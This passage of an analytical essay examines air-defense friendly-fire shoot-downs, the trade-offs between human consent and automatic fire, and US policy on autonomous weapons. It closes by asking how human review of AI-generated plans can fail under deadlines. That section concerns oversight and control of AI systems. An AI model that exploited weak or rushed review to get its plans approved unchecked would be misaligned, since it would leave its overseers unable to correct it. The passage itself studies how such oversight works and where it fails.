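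In October 2004 Hawley's team advised the Army to give operators effective control of Patriot and to build more expert crews. By Hawley's definition, soldiers have effective control only if they make the firing decision themselves, and uncritically accepting the computer's recommendation doesn't count. In November, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot move toward "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" and that crews train on confusing scenarios with events they hadn't been briefed on.

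One result was a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that it replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby and had the same effect "but without the downside," presumably the one that killed Lieutenant White. An officer could now have the launchers prepared without also releasing a shot.

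Weapon Safe would have blocked the accidental launch on 2 April 2003, though the people at the command post might still have consented to a shot seconds later.

The Army also tried moving the decision to a larger team. Traditionally, the small crew in a battery's control station fired the missiles, and battalion headquarters supervised. The new design added a fire coordination center to the battalion command post, modeled loosely on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The center would become the "trigger-puller" if it proved able to improve the crew's understanding of the situation enough to make firing decisions more accurate, and to do so quickly enough. Hawley saw the change as the Army's implicit admission that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements by themselves.

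A larger team would not obviously have prevented the 2003 shoot-downs. The mistake that killed White was made partly at battalion level, where several batteries' reports seemed to confirm one another. Moving the decision to the battalion would help only if its center also had better outside information, such as the Navy's flight plans. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link to its battalion. Under the new arrangement, a battery cut off like this would either be unable to fire or need permission to act alone, and that permission would restore the original problem.

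### Similar errors in the test

The Army put many of its software fixes into an upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), and tested it together with the fire coordination center. Hawley's team, which was evaluating the soldiers' performance, watched the test unit train from the fall of 2005 through the summer of 2006 and became alarmed. The unit was completing its scheduled training events, but its soldiers and crews were not reaching the performance goals.

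Crews in the test then made errors similar to those in Iraq. Hawley writes that fratricides, and conditions likely to cause them, were "still all-too-frequent." The conditions included dropped tracks, tracks the system had matched incorrectly, and lost network connections. The phrase is vague, but any simulated fratricide is discouraging in a test of changes meant to prevent them.

The poor training made it hard to judge whether the new software and the center added anything, as Hawley himself says. Perhaps a well-prepared unit would have used both successfully. But real units were going to receive the upgrade too, and the Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. So the test may still have been a fairly good preview of how soldiers would use the equipment.

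The Army's way of testing made this easy to overlook because it classified soldier performance under "supportability" rather than under how well the system worked. Hawley's team found that the testers wanted to evaluate the hardware and software and to assess the soldiers mostly through questionnaires. Hawley objects that operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know," so they can't report problems they haven't recognized. He says the request to release PDB-6 to the field contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly omitted the human problems.

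Hawley's accounts of the training reforms become less hopeful over the years. In 2007 he expected the Army to revise its training to emphasize deliberate practice and active thinking over drills. His team and the air defense school had run a successful demonstration with expert soldiers as instructors. By 2011 units could buy the extra training equipment, but there had been little follow-up on the new teaching method, which his team considered the most important part. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's director of operational testing had reviewed the most recent Patriot test at the time and again concluded that the system needed more expertise than the Army trained for.

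In 2017 Hawley said that perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. But training time had not increased substantially, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced something they hadn't trained for.

Hawley had recommended these reforms, so he may be harder to satisfy than most observers. But the Army Evaluation Center and the Pentagon's testing office, which did not have the same stake in his ideas, support his account of the tests.

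### Tehran, 2020

Batteries other than Patriot have also been unable to reach their superiors. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier. Iranian air defenses were expecting retaliation, but civilian flights continued.

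The final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, issued in March 2021, attributes the misidentification mainly to a setup error. The unit was using a Tor-M1, a short-range system with its radar and missiles on one vehicle. After moving the vehicle, the crew failed to align it correctly with north, so every direction on its display was wrong by about 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

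An error of this kind moves a target a long way across the map without changing its distance from the radar. An aircraft 20 km from the radar would appear about 32 km from its true position (2 × 20 × sin 52.5°). Its altitude and speed would still be right, so the operator could have had reliable information about both and still been wrong about where the aircraft had come from, which was the best clue that it was an airliner.

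The operator tried to report the target to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. The procedures did not allow him to fire without the center's approval. He fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and launched a second missile soon afterward. The Guard's aerospace commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

This was a strong form of consent on paper, since one person proposed the shot and another had to approve it, but nothing in the equipment enforced that approval. A Patriot crew without authority from the Air Force is similarly tempted to fire anyway if it thinks it is about to die.

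Iran's account should be treated with caution because the military whose unit fired also supplied much of the evidence. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the shoot-down was premeditated, but it rejected Iran's focus on a misaligned radar and a single operator. It also blamed senior officials for keeping the airspace open and for poor command and control. The disaster may have required both the operator's mistake and his superiors' bad decisions.

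### The Gettysburg, 2024

The fighting in the Red Sea tested the Navy's reforms much harder than the years just after 1988 had. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. On the night of 21 December 2024 (Greenwich time), the Truman's jets attacked Houthi targets. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

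At about 23:25 the Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18 approaching the carrier to land. The jet's two aviators watched the launch and thought the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when they saw it turn toward them, and both survived. Within about a minute, the ship fired at a second F/A-18. That missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

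The Navy's heavily censored investigation, released a year later, shows that the crew had several ways to tell a returning jet from a cruise missile, and that most were failing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of intermittent IFF faults. Sometimes the system showed old information, and sometimes it did not display replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to the mode that had failed on the Tornado. The people on watch that night did not know the IFF system wasn't working.

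Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. That evening it went down for about three hours and came back a little over two hours before the shots. The Navy's airborne radar plane was having trouble with its radar. The Gettysburg's crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing, so they presumably had little flight history for the approaching jets.

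People had lost track of the jets too. The strike group had reassigned some aircraft from the raid to defend against the Houthi attack. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the move surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so the two jets still flying toward the carrier were labeled "unknown," and the crew then mistook them for cruise missiles.

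Investigators treated the shots as the captain's decisions, which suggests that the ship was in one of the settings that require consent. It is less certain how long he had to decide. By the earlier estimate, a subsonic cruise missile flying just above the water would leave a crew about 69 seconds. As on the Vincennes, the crew faced that deadline only because they had misidentified the aircraft.

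The time after the first launch is better documented. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that people had taken for a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain, who could have called off an engagement, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard, though these may have been other people's calls. An order in the first few seconds might have prevented the second shot. Lack of time is a much better excuse for the officer at the Patriot command post in 2003, who had less than ten seconds to stop a missile.

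Investigators concluded that the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent," as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs, failed to speak up, and relied too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists contributing causes, including a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defense, but it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and had not taken part in planning that day's raid.

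This was a stricter judgment than Rogers had received. Crowe defended Rogers largely on the basis of what his crew had told him. The Gettysburg investigators compared the captain's decision with all the information available to him, including what his crew had not pointed out. Rogers would have done badly by that standard, since his ship was displaying the airliner's correct altitude. The Gettysburg's captain arguably had the harder problem, because his equipment gave him less information.

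The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. His self-criticism seems fair, because while a captain can be expected to know that his IFF system is unreliable, an admiral decides whether a ship with that problem and so little recent practice with its group should run the group's air defense.

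Navy officials say they have since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. They found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, and they have started 15 training initiatives. The Navy recognized how widespread the fault was only after one of its ships shot down one of its own jets, even though more than 30 warships had been in these operations. One senior official told reporters that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

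### Who fired in Kuwait in 2026?

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six people aboard ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. That phrase suggests another missile battery was responsible, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* mentions the incident alongside the Gettysburg and the 2003 Patriot losses.

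The shooter was more likely a fighter pilot. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in which three people familiar with the first accounts blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited similar sources. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) notes that an attack by a fighter would help explain how everyone survived, since fighters usually carry smaller missiles than ground batteries.

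Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports a third account, from Iranian pilots. They said on state television in June that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait, and that a Kuwaiti jet had then fired on the Americans. The pilots are a poor source because they were claiming credit for the losses, but their account agrees with the American press about who fired.

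If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, we can learn little from the incident about how an air-defense crew approves a computer's proposed engagement, because the pilot would have chosen the target and attacked it from his own aircraft. The same applies to the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command attributed the loss to another American aircraft. Both incidents show that friendly fire remains common in crowded wars, but they don't belong in a comparison of Aegis, Patriot and similar systems. The F-15E incident would belong there if an official investigation found that a Kuwaiti missile battery had fired.

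### The cases side by side

| Aircraft lost | Time available | Human control | Information missed | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | About 4 minutes after the captain heard of it | Consent | The aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code | Mistakes under stress, no negligence |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Probably consent | The jet's transponder had failed and the battery had no data link | Broad classification criteria, weak rules, training and other factors |
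| F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds before launch, then less than 10 seconds | Veto, with launchers on standby | The track's speed and the battery's automatic setting | Crews mistook the jet for a missile and violated launch procedures |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Less than 1 minute | Consent from a higher center, which the operator did not obtain | The radar's directions were wrong by about 105° | Misalignment, lost communication and an unauthorized shot |
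| F/A-18, 2024 | Not public; almost 5 minutes after the first launch without a cease-fire order | Apparently consent | IFF was not working and friendly jets were still returning | An imprudent decision, with poor training, backup and cohesion |

Only one of these five shots clearly came from a system that fired without a person's consent. This doesn't mean that consent is more dangerous, because most air-defense crews may require consent most of the time. If so, most wrong shots would happen under consent even if it prevented many others. But the table does show that restoring consent, as the Defense Science Board wanted for Patriot, can't be enough by itself to stop wrong shots.

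The time available also varied, from seconds to several minutes, as did the accuracy of the displays. The Vincennes's screens were right, but the Tor operator's display was wrong in a way he could not easily see.

Identification failed in every case, usually because a check that should have caught the mistake was broken or missing. In three cases, the people relying on the check did not know about the problem. The Tornado's crew apparently thought their transponder was working, the Tor operator thought his radar was aligned, and the Gettysburg's watch thought its IFF was working.

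An undetected fault of this kind is worse than having no check at all. Suppose a captain thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an approaching track is hostile. If only one friendly aircraft in twenty fails to answer a query, and enemies never answer, then silence raises the chance to 69 percent (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)). But if the ship's own equipment can't display any replies, friends and enemies look equally silent, and the chance is still 10 percent. A captain who knew about the fault would ignore the silence. One who didn't would count it as strong evidence of an attack. (These numbers are invented.)

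Poor links between units also recur, though in different ways. The battery that shot down the Tornado and the Tor operator were cut off from the people who might have corrected them. The admiral who approved the Vincennes's shot could not see the track, and the Patriot units that fired on White reinforced one another's mistake. On the Gettysburg, the network was unreliable and the crew had missed the planning that would have told them what to expect.

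In most cases, people trusted an early label for too long. The Vincennes's crew kept believing the aircraft was an F-14 through several minutes of contrary evidence, and each report made the false missile on the Patriot network more convincing. The Tornado is a weaker example because the crew that shot it down had little time and few ways to doubt the computer. The Gettysburg's jets were first labeled "unknown," which was reasonable, and the crew's mistake was to replace that label with a much more definite one.

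These patterns don't prove that early labels or poor links cause shoot-downs. If crews stick with the first label on 90 percent of all watches, five randomly chosen watches have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of all showing the habit, even if it has no effect. To find out whether it matters, researchers would also have to examine watches on which nothing went wrong.

Records of crews that correctly held fire are scarce. A navy investigates when a ship shoots down a friendly aircraft, or when it holds fire and is hit, as the Stark was. It has little reason to publish a report about a crew that watched a suspicious track for another ten seconds and let it pass. The judgment of the frigate Sides's crew became public because the Vincennes fired at the same airliner, and Alpha Battery's refusal to fire is known mainly from anonymous soldiers who talked to a reporter.

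The number of wrong shots can't be turned into an error rate because the public record doesn't show how often crews correctly held fire. By the time the Truman arrived in December 2024, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in a little over a year, and friendly aircraft were flying through much of that fighting. Crews may have correctly held fire on a few dozen doubtful tracks in that time, or on thousands. With one jet lost, the error rate would be much higher in the first case. The public knows that the Gettysburg targeted and spared a third F/A-18 only because the ship had already shot down the first.

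## When is it right to let a defense fire without approval of each shot?

Commanders have to choose a setting without knowing how many wrong shots it will cause. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks one setting is right everywhere. Participants disagree mostly about how much automatic fire the danger justifies and who should set the limits.

### More missiles than decisions

The best argument for automatic fire depends more on how many missiles arrive at once than on how fast they fly. Suppose twelve subsonic sea-skimming missiles come over the horizon together. By the earlier estimate, the crew has about 69 seconds to decide. If each approval takes ten seconds, the crew can approve six shots, leaving six missiles with nothing fired at them. The crew could lose the ship even if they judged every track correctly.

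Hawley accepts this argument despite his criticism of Patriot's automatic mode. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles clearly requires near-autonomous operation, because the salvo could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. He adds that a crew with only a veto can also do harm by distrusting the system and interfering too much.

Waiting also has a cost when consent arrives in time. Suppose an interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. A ship that fires early can see whether it missed and fire again, so a missile gets through only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the crew uses up the time for a second shot while deciding, the figure is 30 percent. Against six missiles, that is the difference between about 0.5 hits and 1.8. The crew could instead fire two interceptors at each missile at once, but that would take twelve interceptors, compared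 with about eight on average for a ship that can look before firing again. (These numbers are invented.)

A Mach 3 sea-skimming missile leaves the crew only 11 seconds, but it is also among the hardest targets to confuse with a friendly aircraft. A rule that covers only tracks moving at 1 km per second just above the water can't match an airliner or a fighter returning to its carrier, because neither can fly that fast at that height. A subsonic cruise missile leaves more time but is harder to tell from a friendly aircraft, because it flies at about the speed of a jet. The Gettysburg's crew mistook returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles. Speed is also a safeguard only if the track is real. The false missiles on Patriot screens in 2003 evidently moved enough like real ones for the software to classify them as missiles.

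### The Stark and the rules that followed

On 17 May 1987 two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the jet and knew it was Iraqi. They did not expect it to attack them, because Iraq was not fighting the United States and its aircraft regularly flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. The Stark's Phalanx gun was on standby, so it could not fire by itself. In automatic mode it might have stopped at least one of the missiles, although it was mounted at the stern and the ship may have had to turn first to give it a clear shot.

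The Navy's investigators concluded that the existing rules of engagement had already allowed the captain to defend his ship before it was hit. His ship had been unready, but the revised rules dealt largely with permission. Admiral Crowe wrote that they clarified commanders' authority to act when someone showed hostile intent, and that commanders had an unequivocal responsibility to protect their units and people. Captain Rogers took the Vincennes into the Gulf under those rules a year later.

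So the Stark is good evidence for a fairly narrow kind of automatic fire. A Phalanx on automatic would not have shot at Flight 655, because the gun reaches only about 2 km and the airliner was more than 4 km up and still climbing when the Vincennes's missile hit it. Encouraging captains to fire sooner at approaching aircraft was riskier, because it affected decisions about aircraft 10 or 20 miles away, where airliners were flying.

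The Navy had a reason to want those earlier shots. Debris from a missile destroyed at 2 km can still hit the ship, and a captain who waits for the gun has no other defense left if it misses.

### How crews have set their systems since 2024

In the recent Red Sea fighting, crews seem to have kept requiring human consent to fire long-range interceptors, even when this left them very little time. The captain of the USS Mason said he had 9 to 15 seconds for his own decision, and the Gettysburg also seems to have used a setting that required consent.

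An operator normally controls the Phalanx close-in gun directly but can switch it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Horowitz, a political scientist whose former office at the Pentagon rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, writes that Navy ships have used the gun safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles.

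That general statement doesn't show how any particular crew had set its gun. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely reportedly used its Phalanx on a cruise missile about a mile away. A subsonic missile at that distance would have hit the ship about six seconds later, so the gun was probably in automatic mode. The word "safely" also slightly overstates the case. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at chaff that the battleship Missouri had released, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

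The Red Sea was a limited test of the argument that a defense must fire automatically when too many weapons arrive at once for people to approve each shot. One of the largest Houthi attacks, in January 2024, consisted of 21 drones and missiles, which four warships and a carrier's jets shot down together. A single ship facing the same attack might have needed to fire automatically.

Ukraine faces far larger numbers than Patriot did in 2003, when it engaged nine missiles in 30 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of 171 drones a day. A Shahed flies at only about 50 meters per second, so it needs ten minutes to cover 30 km. That gives a crew plenty of time to approve a shot at one drone, but perhaps not enough to approve separate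 shots at a hundred.

Mistakes also tend to do less harm there. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in 2022, and many friendly objects in the air are drones with nobody on board. In the earlier formula, F ÷ (F + H), a smaller F means a crew can reasonably fire with less certainty. But Ukrainian pilots still hunt drones in the same airspace. The figures also show only how much pressure crews are under, not which settings they choose.

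### Approval that exists only on paper

The first argument against automatic fire is that a human veto may not protect anyone. Hawley writes that in roughly 20 years nobody clearly defined the "positive human control" that systems like Patriot were supposed to have, and that officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are so bad at staying alert for rare failures and then working out what to do. If he is right, relying on a veto may make things worse, because a commander who believes that someone at the console will catch mistakes has less reason to hesitate before switching to automatic.

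Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues that short decision times and automation bias turn supervision of newer weapons into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. That seems too short to achieve much, because a person can press a button in five seconds but usually can't check whether the label on the screen is right. Even the crew that shot down the Tornado, a friendly jet, had about a minute. The group would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, so its rule would probably not cover most uses of Aegis or Patriot.

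The person who holds a veto also gets blamed for not using it, even when nobody could have used it in time. In 2003 an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting missiles that reached the F/A-18 in less than ten seconds. Horowitz would hold someone more senior accountable, since in his view someone always authorized the use of force and is accountable for it. That is fairer, if inquiries actually do this. After Flight 655, only an adviser was censured, and Carlucci had the censure withdrawn. The 2003 board's recommendation also concerned a battalion officer, although others had made the automatic mode routine.

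### Has air defense set the standard too low?

*Meaning-less Human Control*, by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, argues that militaries added automation to air defense systems bit by bit over decades, with little public debate. Operators came to understand less about how the computer reached its results and about the situation itself, and had less time to question either. Militaries still described the systems as under human control, so the small role left to the operator came to count as enough. Governments now negotiating over autonomous weapons can point to air defense as an example of acceptable practice, and the low standard may spread to weapons with a much weaker justification for it.

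Horowitz uses Phalanx to show that an automatic weapon can still involve human judgment, because a commander authorizes its use and an operator switches it on. He then applies the idea to an air-to-air missile that finds its own target and can't be recalled, and to an uncrewed aircraft sent to hunt enemy bombers. He expects a robot tank to need much more oversight, and thinks autonomy works better the "cleaner" the battlefield is. But Phalanx is acceptable largely because a missile is about to hit the ship and the gun has a short range, and neither is true of an aircraft hunting bombers.

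The software may also differ. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, which engineers can trace after an accident. Machine-learning systems get their rules from training data, and can fail unpredictably when conditions differ from that data. A good record for rule-based air defenses would therefore be weak evidence that machine-learning systems are reliable.

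Still, militaries do sometimes reduce automation in air defense. The Army gave the firing decision back to Patriot crews in January 1991 and added the Weapon Safe control after 2003. These examples are not very reassuring, because both changes came after the system had fired at something it shouldn't have.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a "human in the loop," and Horowitz confirms that his office left that phrase out on purpose. He thinks it suggests constant supervision that even ordinary guided missiles don't get.

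Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on, even if an operator can override it. Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special fit this definition.

Approving a doctrine statement does not count as selecting a target, because the statement covers a general class of targets, which the directive distinguishes from a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An operator who looked at one salvo and approved firing at all of it would presumably have selected the targets. The crew facing twelve missiles could then make one decision instead of twelve, but that decision might include a friendly jet flying among the missiles.

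Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised defenses are exempt if they engage objects ("materiel targets") in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases, ships or vehicles with people in them. The exemption covers only the senior review, so these systems must still undergo realistic testing. They must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input. Their displays must make clear which actions the system will take and which the operator must take, information badly needed by the tactical director who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready.

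This treatment of supervised defenses has some weak points. A weapon counts as supervised if its *design* lets operators stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," even if a real crew would not have time to do so. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was still trying to override a launch when the missile launched. A fighter with a pilot inside is presumably a materiel target, so the word "materiel" does little to protect aircrews.

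The exemption has also grown. The 2012 version covered the defense of crewed platforms and staffed installations. In 2023 the Department of Defense added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without limiting the addition to time-critical or saturation attacks. This is a good example of the drift that Bode and Watts describe. The argument from saturation depends heavily on the people a missile would kill, so it is weaker when the vessel under attack has no crew.

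The directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. CSIS treated the update as still to come and argued for a wider definition that would include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. In the memorandum, President Trump sought faster adoption of AI with fewer barriers, but he also required systems that people can monitor and correct.

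A Senate committee draft from June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase has never had a clear definition, and the senators tried to make it more specific by requiring that systems allow supervision, offer a way to stop an engagement and keep records of how they selected targets.

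The committee draft would also require the military to collect reports of failures and near misses, which could help with the shortage of evidence about crews who correctly held fire. But the draft is not yet law, and the Pentagon office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Limits that a commander can't relax

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and nongovernmental groups are calling for lethal autonomous weapons to be regulated or banned.

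In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would allow the rest to be used only against objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit how long they operate, over what area and on what scale, and require supervision that lets people step in and switch them off in time.

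The American directive also sets limits on time and area, but they depend on what the commander intends. The Red Cross wants such limits in binding international law, where a commander could not loosen them during a fight. A ship defending itself against missiles in the open ocean could probably comply with them, but a ship under the air corridor from Bandar Abbas could not if its automatic rule covered aircraft.

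### Prudent use

Hawley takes a middle position that he calls prudent use. He thinks crews first have to accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it. They also need real expertise, built through difficult practice cases. He argues that a crew trained by rote becomes as brittle as the software and fails in the same unusual situations. His last condition is that developers try prototypes with expert operators and change them as they go. The Pentagon instead usually fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most of the serious testing until the end, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything.

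He doesn't expect this to remove the danger. He thinks today's systems are in a "dangerous middle ground" where they are not reliable enough to work alone and people are poor at stepping in when they fail. His conditions are also stricter than they sound. He said in 2017 that the Army still fell short on training and development, so taken literally, they would have ruled out automatic mode for many Patriot units.

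The two sides are closer on when to use automatic fire. Hawley, Horowitz and the Red Cross would probably all accept setting a close-in gun to automatic for a few minutes in open ocean while missiles were approaching. Their shared reasons are that the target is a missile, the sky is fairly empty, no airliners are near, and the gun can do little harm beyond a small area. They agree less as these conditions weaken.

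| Situation | Could the target be confused with an aircraft? | Friendly and civilian traffic | Time on automatic | Case for automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in open ocean with missiles approaching | Rarely, at that range | Very light | Minutes | Strong |
| Aegis rule for Mach 3 sea-skimmers only | Hardly ever, if the track is real | Any | Hours | Strong |
| Patriot under a large missile salvo, with aircraft kept away | Sometimes | Light | Minutes | Strong |
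| Aegis rule for subsonic cruise missiles while a carrier's jets are landing | Easily | Heavy | Hours | Weak |
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Yes, and some tracks were false | Very heavy | Weeks | Weak |

Limiting how long a system may fire automatically can greatly reduce the danger to friendly aircraft. Suppose, as before, that an automatic system would fire on two friendly aircraft in 30 days and 41,000 flights. If commanders had switched it on for only ten minutes around each of the nine Iraqi missiles, it would have been on for 90 of the 43,200 minutes in that period and would have defended against the missiles just as well. If flights and errors were spread evenly, the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would have fallen from 2 to about 0.004.

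It is hard to know when to switch to automatic fire. If a crew relies on its own radar, a false missile track will prompt it to switch when it shouldn't, much as a false track prompted the order that killed White. A satellite that detects the heat of a launch would be a better trigger, because interference between radars doesn't affect it. Ships often can't count on such a warning. A sea-skimming missile may first appear at the horizon, so a ship that expects one has to leave its defense on automatic for longer. The captain can compensate by setting tighter limits on the speed, height and range of the targets it may fire at.

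Someone also has to notice when the conditions no longer hold. The sky around a carrier may contain only enemy missiles for ten minutes and then fill with returning jets. A captain who leaves automatic fire on during a raid needs a reliable record of which aircraft are still out. On the night the Gettysburg fired, people on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

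## What do these cases predict for people reviewing AI plans against the clock?

Air defense crews decide about one track at a time. AI systems now propose whole plans, such as which aircraft should attack which targets or which commands to run on a company's servers. People review each plan, sometimes with help from other AI systems, and must approve it before it starts. The shoot-downs suggest five ways this kind of review could fail under a deadline. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on all five, though much of it is indirect.

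### Separate jobs for planning, judging and acting

Eric Drexler's *The open agency model* describes this arrangement most clearly. Drexler contrasts it with a single powerful AI agent that makes its own plans and acts on them. In an open agency, some AI systems generate many different proposals, others criticize them to help people choose, and others carry out the chosen one within a set budget and schedule. Most proposals are discarded. These are roles, so the same large AI system could fill several of them.

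Drexler thinks imperfect AI is safer to use when the planner has to write its plan in a form others can read and reviewers can reject a plan that it explains poorly. This depends on reviewers having time to read. Drexler says the model fits best with jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, and he contrasts these with driving a car, where decisions come quickly. Air defense is therefore outside the range he recommends, but it shows what can happen when an organization keeps the approval step and removes most of the time for it.

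Some readers of the essay doubted that choosing among plans gives people much control. One pointed out that even picking the best of four billion proposals conveys only 32 bits of information about what a person wants, while a plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bits. Picking one of ten conveys about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). The reader suggested giving feedback on successive versions instead. That would give reviewers more influence, but each round takes time.

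### A time budget for plans

The earlier formula for an approaching missile needs only small changes to work for a plan:

time to review = time until the plan must start − time to produce it − time to send out the orders

In a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force has measured how long it takes to produce a plan. In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and a military team wrote software to match weapons to targets, and air battle managers did the task with and without it. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying the software generated ten options in about 8 seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three.

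The table uses those two times. The other numbers are invented: orders take 2 minutes to send, and a reviewer needs 15 seconds to check one part of a plan.

| | People plan | AI plans, same deadline | AI plans, shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the plan must start | 20 min | 20 min | 5 min |
| Time to produce it | 16 min | 8 s | 8 s |
| Time to send orders | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
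| Left for review | 2 min | 17 min 52 s | 2 min 52 s |
| Parts the reviewer can check | 8 | 71 | 11 |

Suppose each option has twelve parts to check, such as fuel, weather and nearby civilians. Ten options then need 120 checks, which take half an hour. The reviewer can check nearly six of the ten options within the 20-minute deadline, but can't finish even one within the 5-minute deadline.

The first column looks worse than it is because people who spend 16 minutes building a plan check much of it as they go. Airline pilots who entered clearances by hand noticed more mistakes for the same reason. A person who receives a finished plan has to do all of that checking afterward.

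Faster planning therefore gives reviewers more time only if commanders keep the same deadline, and they have obvious reasons to shorten it. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the Pentagon had cut the time for synchronizing targeting in the Central Command region from weeks to hours, and presented this as an achievement. Some of the time saved may have gone to review, but Stanley described the gain as one of speed.

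The software can also produce more plans than anyone could read. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about one every 0.6 seconds. The software ranked them, so in practice the ranking largely determined the choice before a person saw any of the solutions.

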